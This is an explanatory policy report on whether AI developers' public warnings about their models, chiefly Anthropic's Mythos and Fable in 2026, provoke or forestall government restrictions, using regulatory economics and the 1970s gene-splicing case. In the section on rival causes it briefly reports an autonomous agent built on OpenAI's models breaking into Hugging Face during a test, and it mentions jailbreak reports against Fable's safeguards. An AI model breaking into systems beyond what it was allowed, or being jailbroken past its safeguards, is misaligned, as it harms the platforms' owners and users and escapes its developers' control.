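# Publicly labelling an AI model as dangerous, and how governments respond

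## What labelling a model dangerous means, and what governments can do in response

AI companies and government officials sometimes say publicly that a particular AI model could do serious harm. People disagree about whether such statements lead to government restrictions or help prevent them, and the events of 2026 show why. In April, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced a model that it would not sell to the public because the model could threaten computer security. On 2 June, President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to vet the most capable models. Ten days later, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline.

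Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, interprets this sequence as a company having its own warnings turned against it. That may be right, but the sequence would look much the same if officials had acted on their own tests, a private tip or a grudge against the company, and there is some evidence for each.

### The forms of a danger label

In this report, a danger label is a public statement by a developer, an official or a researcher that a particular model or technology could cause serious harm. In AI, the labels mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They take several forms, which differ considerably in how precise they are and in who decides when to issue them.

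A launch announcement is the most visible way to label a model dangerous. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview as so skilled at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Such an announcement quickly reaches newspapers and ministers, but it also advertises the product, which is one reason sceptics discount it.

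The system card, a safety report that a developer publishes with a model, contains the test results behind the announcement. The card for Mythos Preview was 244 pages long and, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. Even a card that long leaves things out. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend that developers limit public disclosures to redacted or high-level summaries and share sensitive details with regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels. Where developers follow that advice, a government knows more about the model than the public does and may act on information the public cannot see.

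A developer can also declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer set in advance and at which it promised stronger safeguards. In principle this is the most exact kind of label, because the criterion existed before the model did, but the developer writes the criterion, revises it and judges whether the model meets it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A decision not to apply the label can be as contestable as a decision to apply it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not reached the higher of the biology thresholds but complained that nobody outside could tell what score would have counted. He rejected the company's judgement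 that the model had not crossed a second threshold, on speeding up AI research. He cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, that AI was making such research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times faster. METR's figure referred to a somewhat different internal model, so it does not settle the dispute.

Developers can also label a model dangerous through their actions. In a restricted release, a developer gives a model only to chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In a staged release, it publishes a model in steps, from weaker to stronger versions, and watches for harm between the steps. A developer can also act before the model exists. In late November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had moved the first phase of training its next advanced model from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic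 προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that his reasons were to protect the model better against theft and to do more work on its alignment, that is, on making it behave as its developers intend. Such decisions cost money, so they are harder to dismiss as talk, but developers can also use them as arguments. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their own paused models on the same day that they asked for tighter rules.

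An official, by contrast, may call a model dangerous to defend something the government has already done. Gold reported in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs* that after the Commerce Department's June order, Trump's adviser David Sacks described the flaw at issue as one that let people operate a "cyber weapon". The restriction came before the label, so the label cannot have caused it.

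Lastly, an employee may leak information that the employer would rather keep private. California has a law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies, according to Gold. News of Mythos did leak, though apparently by accident. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026), a vendor's blog and not a strong source, dates the leak to 26 March, twelve days before the announcement. If that date is correct, the time between warning and response should be counted from the leak rather than the announcement.

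### One model, or AI in general

All of these forms concern a particular model, but the same people often issue warnings about AI as a whole too. On 27 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 19,000 words that, by Stan's account, called AI a "serious civilisational challenge". The essay gave officials no specific product to restrict, whereas the April announcement identified a product, one of its abilities and the company responsible for it.

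A single statement can also contain both kinds. In his November statement, Amodei called for federal law on all advanced models and shared news about one unfinished model of his own, so a government that responded could have been responding to either.

Even a label on a single model leaves some doubt about what it covers. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. The danger Anthropic had described came from the underlying model, and the case for selling Fable depended on the safeguards working. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. If someone finds a good enough jailbreak for Fable, everything Anthropic said about Mythos also applies to Fable. The June dispute was largely about whether anyone had found one.

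### The level of response

Later sections use a common scale, the level of response, to compare what governments did in cases from different decades and technologies. The scale, shown below, is specific to this report and is not an established index.

- **Level 0, none.** OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed publicly available in June 2026, although Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) credited it with the very ability that had alarmed officials.
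- **Level 1, meetings and advisories.** US officials met AI developers to discuss next steps, as iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) in early December.
- **Level 2, voluntary agreements.** On 29 September six technology companies signed commitments on internal controls and audits, which Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as voluntary.
- **Level 3, reporting or audit duties.** A Californian law, SB 53, obliges developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, as Charnock and colleagues note.
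- **Level 4, approval or a licence before release.** From 26 June Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence only to organisations on a government list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- **Level 5, an order to withdraw.** A bill in the House of Representatives would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of a frontier system, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains.

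The scale ranks measures only by how much compulsion they involve. Commerce lifted its June controls after 18 days, while the Californian duty continues every quarter. One could reasonably argue that the Californian duty will matter more, even though it is milder.

Bills need separate treatment, since a bill shows only what some legislators want. The shutdown power above is one example. Another is the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The Act would be a level 4 measure if Congress passed it, but until then the government's actual response is whatever the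 law already provides.

A harder problem is that an order's legal form can differ from its effect. The order of 12 June was an export control, a legal requirement to hold a licence before giving a product or technical knowledge to foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those on Anthropic's own staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for every customer. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog concluded that the government "effectively withdrew a technology globally" through a secret letter. The order was therefore level 4 in form and level 5 in effect, and both levels are worth recording when they differ.

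A government request can also constrain a company without formally binding it. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. This was formally only a request, but OpenAI replied that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", which suggests that the company did not feel entirely free to refuse.

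### Why the cause is hard to establish

If a developer calls its model dangerous and a restriction follows, at least four things other than the label could have caused the restriction.

The first possible explanation for a government's response is the model's capability itself. If a model can break into most software, a competent security agency will want a say in who gets it, whatever the developer says publicly. The June order on voluntary vetting followed months of reported argument inside the administration, with one side worried about how advanced models could help hackers, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only eight weeks before the order, so some of that argument may well predate the label.

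Private briefings are difficult to rule out because outsiders seldom see them. Anthropic says that US and British government testers spent weeks probing Fable's safeguards before the launch, alongside private testers and its own staff. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was already running a voluntary programme to evaluate models before release. According to Gold, the jailbreak report that preceded the June ban reached the government from Amazon, not through a public statement.

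Incidents are a third possibility. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their shutdown bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill might not cover that break-in, even though the timing suggests a connection. It applies only to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that a developer offers to third parties, while the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Either the sponsors had drafted most of the bill before the disclosure or they drafted it loosely, and the dates alone don't show which.

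Politics also affects how governments respond. The Pentagon had been quarrelling with Anthropic since the start of the year over the limits the company wanted on military use of its models, and it later declared the company a "supply chain risk". That was a danger label of a sort, but it applied to a firm and arose from a contract dispute. The NSA kept working with Anthropic, which suggests that the government was not united in hostility. Political pressure can also weaken a response. Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Elections further complicate what Congress does next. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,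 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

Three checks help to sort a label's influence from these rivals, although none of them is decisive.

Timing is one check on whether a label caused a government response. The response must come after the label, and the case is stronger if the label is more recent than any rival event. This counts against the April announcement as the cause of the June ban, because the announcement was 66 days old by then, while Fable's release was three days old and the Amazon report was also recent. The check is much weaker when a company warns constantly, because every government action then follows some warning. Signing dates can also mislead. The voluntary order is dated 2 June, but the president was ready to sign something on 21 May, so he had made up his mind before the signing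 date.

Officials who acted because of a label may quote it, name the model or borrow the developer's description in their documents. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order of 2 June, names no company or model. It refers to "covered frontier models", which the NSA identifies using a classified test. The Commerce letter of 12 June names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but gives no reason for restricting them, according to Bloomberg's account in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). These omissions are weak evidence either way about whether a label influenced officials, who may not want to admit that a company's publicity did so. A Commerce official also told Congress that the letter never went through interagency review (S&P Global, 2026), so there are probably fewer records to consult.

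**Comparing the model with a similar one that carried no label** is potentially the strongest check and the hardest to carry out, because it requires two models of about equal ability whose developers spoke about them differently. Anthropic, an interested party, chose GPT-5.5 for the comparison, saying that it had the same ability and had not been banned. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, saw the research behind the order and found "no unique capabilities" in it that would justify such a reaction. His assessment gives the comparison some independent support, although similar results on one set of software flaws do not show that two models are equal overall.

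Some restrictions may also be unknown to the public. US export law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence, as Just Security explains, so a model that appears unrestricted may not be. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, members of Congress asked whether any other AI developer had received such a notice. The request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 did become public, and by Gold's account the White House made it because of what the model could do. If so, officials might have acted against Mythos even if Anthropic had said nothing about it, though by the time they approached OpenAI they could draw on their experience with Mythos.

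## How a warning can lead to restrictions or stave them off

A company that publicly restrains itself can prompt stricter regulation or help prevent it. Economists have studied such restraint most closely in environmental regulation, where Innes and Sam (2008) list both effects among a company's possible motives. A voluntary cut in pollution may deter campaigners from lobbying for tighter standards, or it may lead to tighter standards that hurt the company's rivals. Labelling a model dangerous can similarly draw officials' attention to it and give them reasons to restrict it, but it can also persuade them that the developer has the problem under control. The outcome depends largely on what else the developer does and how easily the government can act.

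### Getting onto the agenda

Governments can attend to only a few problems at a time. The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* described policymaking as three streams: problems competing for attention, policies already proposed, and politics, which includes party strength, interest groups and the national mood. When the streams join, advocates of a policy have a brief chance to get it adopted. Statistics alone seldom make the streams join. Kingdon thought that a problem usually needs "a little push" (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). He called such a push a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that moves a problem up the political agenda.

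In 1997 Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes or reveals possible harm, concentrated in an identifiable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. The launch announcement for Mythos Preview fits most of this definition, since revealing possible harm is enough. The last condition is doubtful, because developers often brief officials before they tell the public. Warnings also stop being rare if a developer issues one with every new model. They then become more like what Kingdon called indicators, measurements that accumulate slowly and that officials find easy to put aside.

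Public attention often produces no policy change. Many disasters fail to mobilise anyone, as DeLeo and colleagues point out, and school shootings in the United States regularly dominate the news without changing the law, partly because opposing groups promote their own accounts of the problem. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Even when a law follows, it may do little more than add money to existing programmes. A single event is also less likely to lead to change than repeated experience of the same problem. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, adds that interest groups often work to expand or contain an issue after an event, and that the results differ with the groups involved. This suggests that a danger label will have its largest effect where officials have already drafted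 a measure and need only an occasion to pursue it.

### Why officials may take the developer's word

An official who notices a warning still has to decide whether to believe it. Companies mostly praise their products, and officials discount that praise. A company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interest, which makes it more credible. American courts reason similarly. Under the rules of evidence, they can admit certain second-hand statements that exposed the speaker to financial loss or prosecution, because a reasonable person would have made those statements only if they were true.

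The inference works only if the statement goes against the speaker's interest. A tobacco company that conceded in 1960 that cigarettes cause cancer would have lost customers and attracted lawsuits. An AI developer that says its model finds software flaws better than almost any human is describing something that banks and security agencies would like to buy. Officials therefore have reason to look at what the developer gives up. A costly signal is a statement backed by a sacrifice that someone who did not believe it would be unlikely to make. Forgoing months of revenue can be such a sacrifice, while a paragraph in a press release requires none. Even forgone revenue is ambiguous, because a developer without enough chips to serve the public loses little by restricting a release.

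Officials can also quote a warning later. American courts can strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency cannot explain it, and the developer's own system card may supply an explanation that the developer can hardly dispute. Policy advocates can quote the warning outside court too. Birkland (2018) observes that an event gives advocates of a policy rhetorical devices that make their arguments more effective. If a developer writes that a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, an opponent can quote the sentence out of context and leave out the part about safeguards.

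The wording of a warning can influence whether officials act and which measure they choose. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the way people describe a problem narrows the solutions they consider. "Cyber weapon", the phrase David Sacks used about the flaw in Fable, suggests an export control. If a developer described the same flaw as a product defect, officials would think about recalls and liability.

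### How restraint can forestall rules

Developers can pair a warning with a sacrifice in order to keep the government away. Forestalling means limiting oneself voluntarily so that the government sees less need for binding rules. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, worked out when this pays, using pollution as their case. In the model, which Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) had first circulated as a working paper, events run in three steps:

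1. Companies decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The model assumes that they cannot go back on the decision.
2. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter limit. If they do, the companies lobby against them.
3. Companies produce and sell their goods under whatever total limit results.

Lobbying would get consumers a stricter limit, but they would have to pay for the campaign. They will therefore accept a weaker voluntary cut as long as it leaves them no worse off. If *U* is the benefit that consumers get from a given cut, *m* what they would spend on lobbying and *f* the fixed cost of getting organised, they stay at home when

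*U*(voluntary cut) ≥ *U*(total cut after lobbying) − *m* − *f*.

Companies that want to forestall a law make the smallest cut that will keep consumers from lobbying for one. If getting organised is very expensive, consumers would never lobby, so companies need do nothing. As organising becomes cheaper, companies have to offer larger cuts. If it becomes cheap enough, satisfying consumers can cost companies more than fighting them, and companies may stop making voluntary cuts. Forestalling a law also works over a narrower range of organising costs when companies cannot coordinate, because each would prefer its rivals to make the cuts.

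In the model, forestalling regulation is not necessarily bad for the public. Both sides save the cost of a political fight and end up better off than if the government had regulated companies that had volunteered nothing. This result depends on neither side's lobbying having much effect on how well the other's lobbying works. It also compares forestalling with a political fight that, in the model, produces less pollution control than would be best for society.

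Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals that American manufacturers released without any legal limit. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Relative to the value of goods shipped, they were lower in states where more people belonged to two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. The researchers used this membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. But people who care about the environment may avoid polluted states, so low pollution could have caused high membership. To address this, the researchers replaced each state's actual membership with a prediction based on other facts, such as education and voting. That is a reasonable approach, but well-educated states may have cleaner industry for reasons unrelated to any threat.

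A federal programme also makes the evidence harder to interpret. In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut these same 17 chemicals voluntarily. Releases of them fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals companies had to report. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that the programme signalled possible regulation, but it also offered companies favourable publicity and some technical help. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions another explanation for voluntary restraint in general, that cutting pollution may also cut waste and so save money.

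The figures suggest that companies restrain themselves when they fear regulation. A larger gap in the evidence is that the figures do not show that this restraint prevented any regulation, which is the part of the theory that matters most for danger labels.

The theory needs some care when applied to AI. It assumes that restraint is binding, as when a company builds a cleaner process into its factory, but a developer can withhold a model in April and sell it in June. Maxwell and colleagues do allow for a company that uses advertising to tie its image irrevocably to its restraint, so a loud public warning might help make a developer's restraint binding. The effect of restraint also depends on how easily the government can act. Passing a law takes years of organising, while an official who can restrict a model by letter needs almost no effort. Voluntary restraint should therefore be better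 at forestalling legislation from Congress than restrictions from the Commerce Department. One developer's restraint also doesn't stop competitors from releasing similar models, so officials may still want a rule for everyone.

### What the warner may gain

So far the developer has wanted to avoid regulation, but some companies welcome it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves their interests. A small industry with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of consumers who would each lose a little. This idea is now called regulatory capture, which means that rules are shaped to serve the firms they should govern. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

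Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 how a company can profit from something that raises its own costs if it raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a testing rule adds $1 to a large company's cost per unit and $5 to its smaller rivals' costs. If the rivals' higher costs push the market price up by $3, the large company earns $2 more on every unit it sells. In AI, a safety team or an outside audit costs about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so rules that require them cost small developers more per customer.

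Rules like these also need a public justification. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes how such a justification arises. Yandle had joined a government council in 1976, expecting to teach regulators some economics, and found that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules. His title refers to American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they shut down the legal competition. Regulators were content because the laws were simple to administer. In a later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". It is also harder to apply to AI, because one company can be both bootlegger and Baptist. Its staff may sincerely fear the model while its shareholders benefit from a licensing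 rule.

A warning can also bring a developer prestige and sales even if no regulation follows, since a model that could break into most software must be powerful. Critics have accused particular developers of using warnings this way since OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader version of the charge, that talk of human extinction feeds hype and investment. Funding for generative AI had risen nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues found no evidence that warnings caused the rise, and thought it more likely that ChatGPT's success had produced both the investment and the worry. Their argument concerns warnings about AI in general, and the charge is harder to dismiss for a launch announcement, which also advertises a product.

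A self-serving warning can still be true. A roofer who says your roof leaks stands to gain from the repair, but the sensible response is to look at the roof. His motive makes him more likely to say the same about a sound roof, so his word deserves less weight.

A rule that favours large companies may still be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's view. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far better than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close, but such rules may improve health or safety on balance. The introduction to ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) finds the evidence of political distortion overwhelming but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem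 it addresses. Another ProMarket essay argues that Stigler "overclaims" in his best-known line. The argument that industries capture regulation is therefore a good reason to ask who writes the tests and whether small developers need an exemption, but it cannot settle whether a model is hazardous.

Swoboda and colleagues go further and doubt that exaggerating danger would be a sensible strategy. Tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down, and an AI company that played them up would probably bring more regulation on itself. This claim rests on reasoning, not measurement, and one co-author, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in AI development. The claim also assumes that regulation would hurt the company, which Stigler and Yandle deny. Who is right depends on how much a particular rule would cost a particular developer compared with its rivals.

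### What an official can learn from words and from silence

Economists would call a warning cheap talk if the developer loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 how much information such statements can convey. Suppose a model's hazard is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows the value. A government official wants the strictness of her response to match the hazard, while the developer always wants it to be 10 points lower.

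Exact reports are useless in this situation. If the official believed them, the developer would take 10 points off every figure, and once she realised this she would stop believing them. A vague report can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only whether the hazard is below or above 70, and the official sets strictness at the average hazard for that range, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". A developer whose model is at exactly 70 would like a strictness of 60, which is equally far from both. Developers with safer models prefer 35 and those with more hazardous models prefer 85, so none of them has a reason to lie.

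The developer's messages become vaguer as its interests diverge from the official's. In this example, once the developer wants a response 25 points lower than the official does, its messages convey no information. The same applies to a developer that wants stricter rules than the official, as Yandle's bootleggers would. This may partly explain why danger labels tend to use loose phrases such as "could cause serious harm".

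The result changes if an official can check what developers say. In separate 1981 articles, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed why sellers with good news will then publish it, and why everyone can treat silence as bad news. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If the official assumes that a silent developer has the average score of 5, every developer with a higher score will publish. Those still silent now average 2.5, so developers above 2.5 publish too. This continues until only the developer with the lowest score has no reason to publish.

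This reasoning fails easily because it assumes that developers cannot lie about their scores, that publishing them has few drawbacks, and that the official knows each developer has a score to publish. A developer may stay silent because it has not run the test, or because it fears that the details would help attackers.

AI poses a further difficulty because danger is easier to demonstrate than safety. A developer can prove that a model can break into a web browser by showing the break-in, but it cannot prove that nobody will ever get the model to do so. Outside testers can make safety easier to demonstrate if officials trust them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts who wanted independent evaluators to be able to challenge developers' assessments, and who thought that no organisation should sell services to a developer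 and later audit it.

### A worked example

Most real warnings lie somewhere between cheap talk and proof. An example with invented figures shows how an official might weigh one.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 (10%) are seriously hazardous. Developers issue warnings for 90% of the hazardous models and 30% of the safe ones, which makes 90 true warnings and 270 false ones. A model with a warning therefore has a 25% chance of being hazardous (90 out of 360), and a model without one has a 1.6% chance (10 out of 640).

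A hazardous model does 100 units of harm if the official leaves it alone. A restriction has a downside of 20 units and, for simplicity, prevents all the harm. She should restrict a model when the chance that it is hazardous is greater than 20%, because its expected harm is then greater than 20 units.

| Situation | Chance of hazard | Harm if hazardous | Expected harm | Official's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
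| Before any statement | 10% | 100 | 10 | Leave alone |
| Developer is silent | 1.6% | 100 | 1.6 | Leave alone |
| Developer warns | 25% | 100 | 25 | Restrict |
| Developer warns, but warnings sell products | 14% | 100 | 14 | Leave alone |
| Developer warns and withholds the model | 25% | 60 | 15 | Leave alone |

In the fourth row, warnings have become good advertising, so developers issue them for 60% of safe models. This adds up to 540 false warnings alongside the same 90 true ones, and the chance of a hazard after a warning falls to 14%. The official stops restricting once developers issue warnings for more than 40% of safe models. Competitors' publicity therefore makes a warning about a truly hazardous model less believable, even if its developer has never exaggerated.

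In the last row, the developer forestalls a restriction by withholding its model from the public. This cuts the possible harm to 60 and the expected harm to 15, which is less than a restriction would cost. Cutting the possible harm to anything below 80 would have been enough.

That calculation holds fixed the cost of the restriction and the official's estimate of the chance of a hazard, and both might well change. Banning the sale of a model that nobody can buy costs very little, and if the restriction now costs less than 15, the official should impose it after all. Withholding a model is also a costly signal. Suppose that developers would both warn and withhold for 90% of hazardous models but only 10% of safe ones. The chance of a hazard is then 50%, the expected harm is 30 even after the reduction to 60, and the official restricts. Withholding the model reduces the danger but also makes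 the warning more believable, and in this version the second effect is stronger.

The example also shows how officials can tire of warnings that are still useful. When the official is right to restrict every model that gets a warning, three out of four of those models are safe. If she judges the warnings by how many came true, she will see mostly false alarms. Even a correct warning will look like a false alarm if the restriction succeeds, because the harm never appears.

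Attention fades even without false alarms. DeLeo and colleagues describe a cycle, first set out by Anthony Downs in 1972, in which "alarmed discovery" of a problem gives way to declining interest as people see what a solution would cost. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls a related condition "narrative numbing" and points to the flood of information, falsehood and political polarisation that came with the Covid-19 pandemic. A new event can revive interest, but an official who no longer trusts the people who warn her may ignore that event too.

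### What happens to later warnings

The official in the example treats each model separately, but developers learn from what happens to one another. If one developer publishes alarming test results and loses its market, while a competitor with a similar model says nothing and keeps selling, the next developer has good reason to disclose less.

Developers of hazardous models have the most to lose from a restriction, so they may be the first to stop issuing warnings. If they warn only half the time, while developers of safe models still warn 30% of the time, a warning raises the chance of a hazard to just 16%, and the official no longer restricts anything. Among models without a warning, 7% are now hazardous instead of 1.6%. Across the 1,000 models, her losses from restrictions and unprevented harm rise from 8,200 to 10,000, the same as if nobody had ever issued a warning.

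Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe had a similar worry about legal liability. They suggested a safe harbour, which would legally protect anyone who reports a risk in good faith, because without it developers may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. They pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs as a neutral body because companies hesitated to give safety data directly to their regulator. Like Charnock and colleagues, they favoured sharing sensitive details only with trusted bodies. These are experts' opinions, and nobody has yet measured how much AI developers hold back. Jackson and colleagues also note that commercial and geopolitical pressures already encourage developers to understate risks, so fear of punishment would not be their only reason to stay silent.

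A safe harbour can protect a developer from lawsuits and fines over what it disclosed, but it cannot make up for the sales the developer loses when an official restricts the model. If it also ruled out restrictions, the disclosure would be of little use to the official.

Compulsory disclosure avoids part of this problem because companies cannot choose to stay silent. For example, a 1986 law required manufacturers to report their releases of hundreds of chemicals, including the toxic ones that Maxwell and colleagues studied. When the government first published the figures in June 1989, companies that had reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Those whose shares fell furthest later cut their releases more than others in their industry. Because they all had to report, none of them suffered for being more candid than its competitors. For AI, a reporting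 law would also have to specify which tests developers must run. Otherwise, a developer that feared a test's result could avoid reporting it by not running the test.

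## Gene splicing and ozone-depleting chemicals, 1973 to 1987

In 1974 scientists published two warnings about harm that nobody had yet observed. Molecular biologists warned about gene splicing, a technique they used themselves, and postponed some of their own experiments. Two chemists in California warned that a family of gases could deplete the ozone layer, which the manufacturers disputed for more than a decade. The United States banned most uses of the gases in spray cans in 1978, but Congress never passed a law on gene splicing. This difference is not strong evidence that a field can avoid government regulation by restraining itself, partly because the biologists' warning led to local restrictions and nearly led to federal ones.

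### What the biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA combined from different sources, often different species. Biologists make it with enzymes that cut DNA at particular points. In 1972 researchers found that one such enzyme, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA cut with it will join. They could open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, splice in a gene from a toad or a virus, and put the ring into *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium. As the bacteria multiplied, they copied the new gene.

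*E. coli* also lives in the human gut, where it can swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A gene for antibiotic resistance or a toxin might therefore spread from a laboratory to the public. Some scientists worried more about cancer. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned him to object, and that autumn Berg postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

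Donald Fredrickson (1991) explains in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* why such worries were reasonable. He directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for most of the controversy. He writes that many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection.

### From a letter to a set of rules

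In June 1973, at a research conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described how he and a colleague had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Participants voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and the conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to its president. Singer and Söll (1973) called some of the possible hybrid molecules "potentially hazardous" to laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee to recommend guidelines if these seemed necessary, but did not ask anyone to stop work.

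The academy gave the job to Berg, whose committee went much further. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

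They also asked the NIH to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay worthwhile research.

The letter was a credible signal because its signers included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done the plasmid work together and were among those with the most to lose from a pause. Everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The sacrifice was modest, however, because other gene-splicing experiments could continue and the pause lasted only about seven months.

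It ended at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, where about 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over. Most of the talks were technical, but on the third evening a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence, liability and the agencies that might regulate their laboratories. One lawyer suggested that the secretary of labour might have the final say over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules before they left.

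Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, had the opposite worry and warned that strict recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation". So the participants were already arguing about whether self-restraint would prevent legislation or become the basis for it. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including Lederberg, Cohen and James Watson. Cohen and Watson had signed the letter asking for the pause.

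The NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued detailed guidelines, which assigned each type of experiment levels of physical and biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, with airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. A P3 laboratory needed low air pressure so that air would not flow out. Biological containment started at EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which seldom settles in the human gut. For EK2, researchers needed a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, they had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

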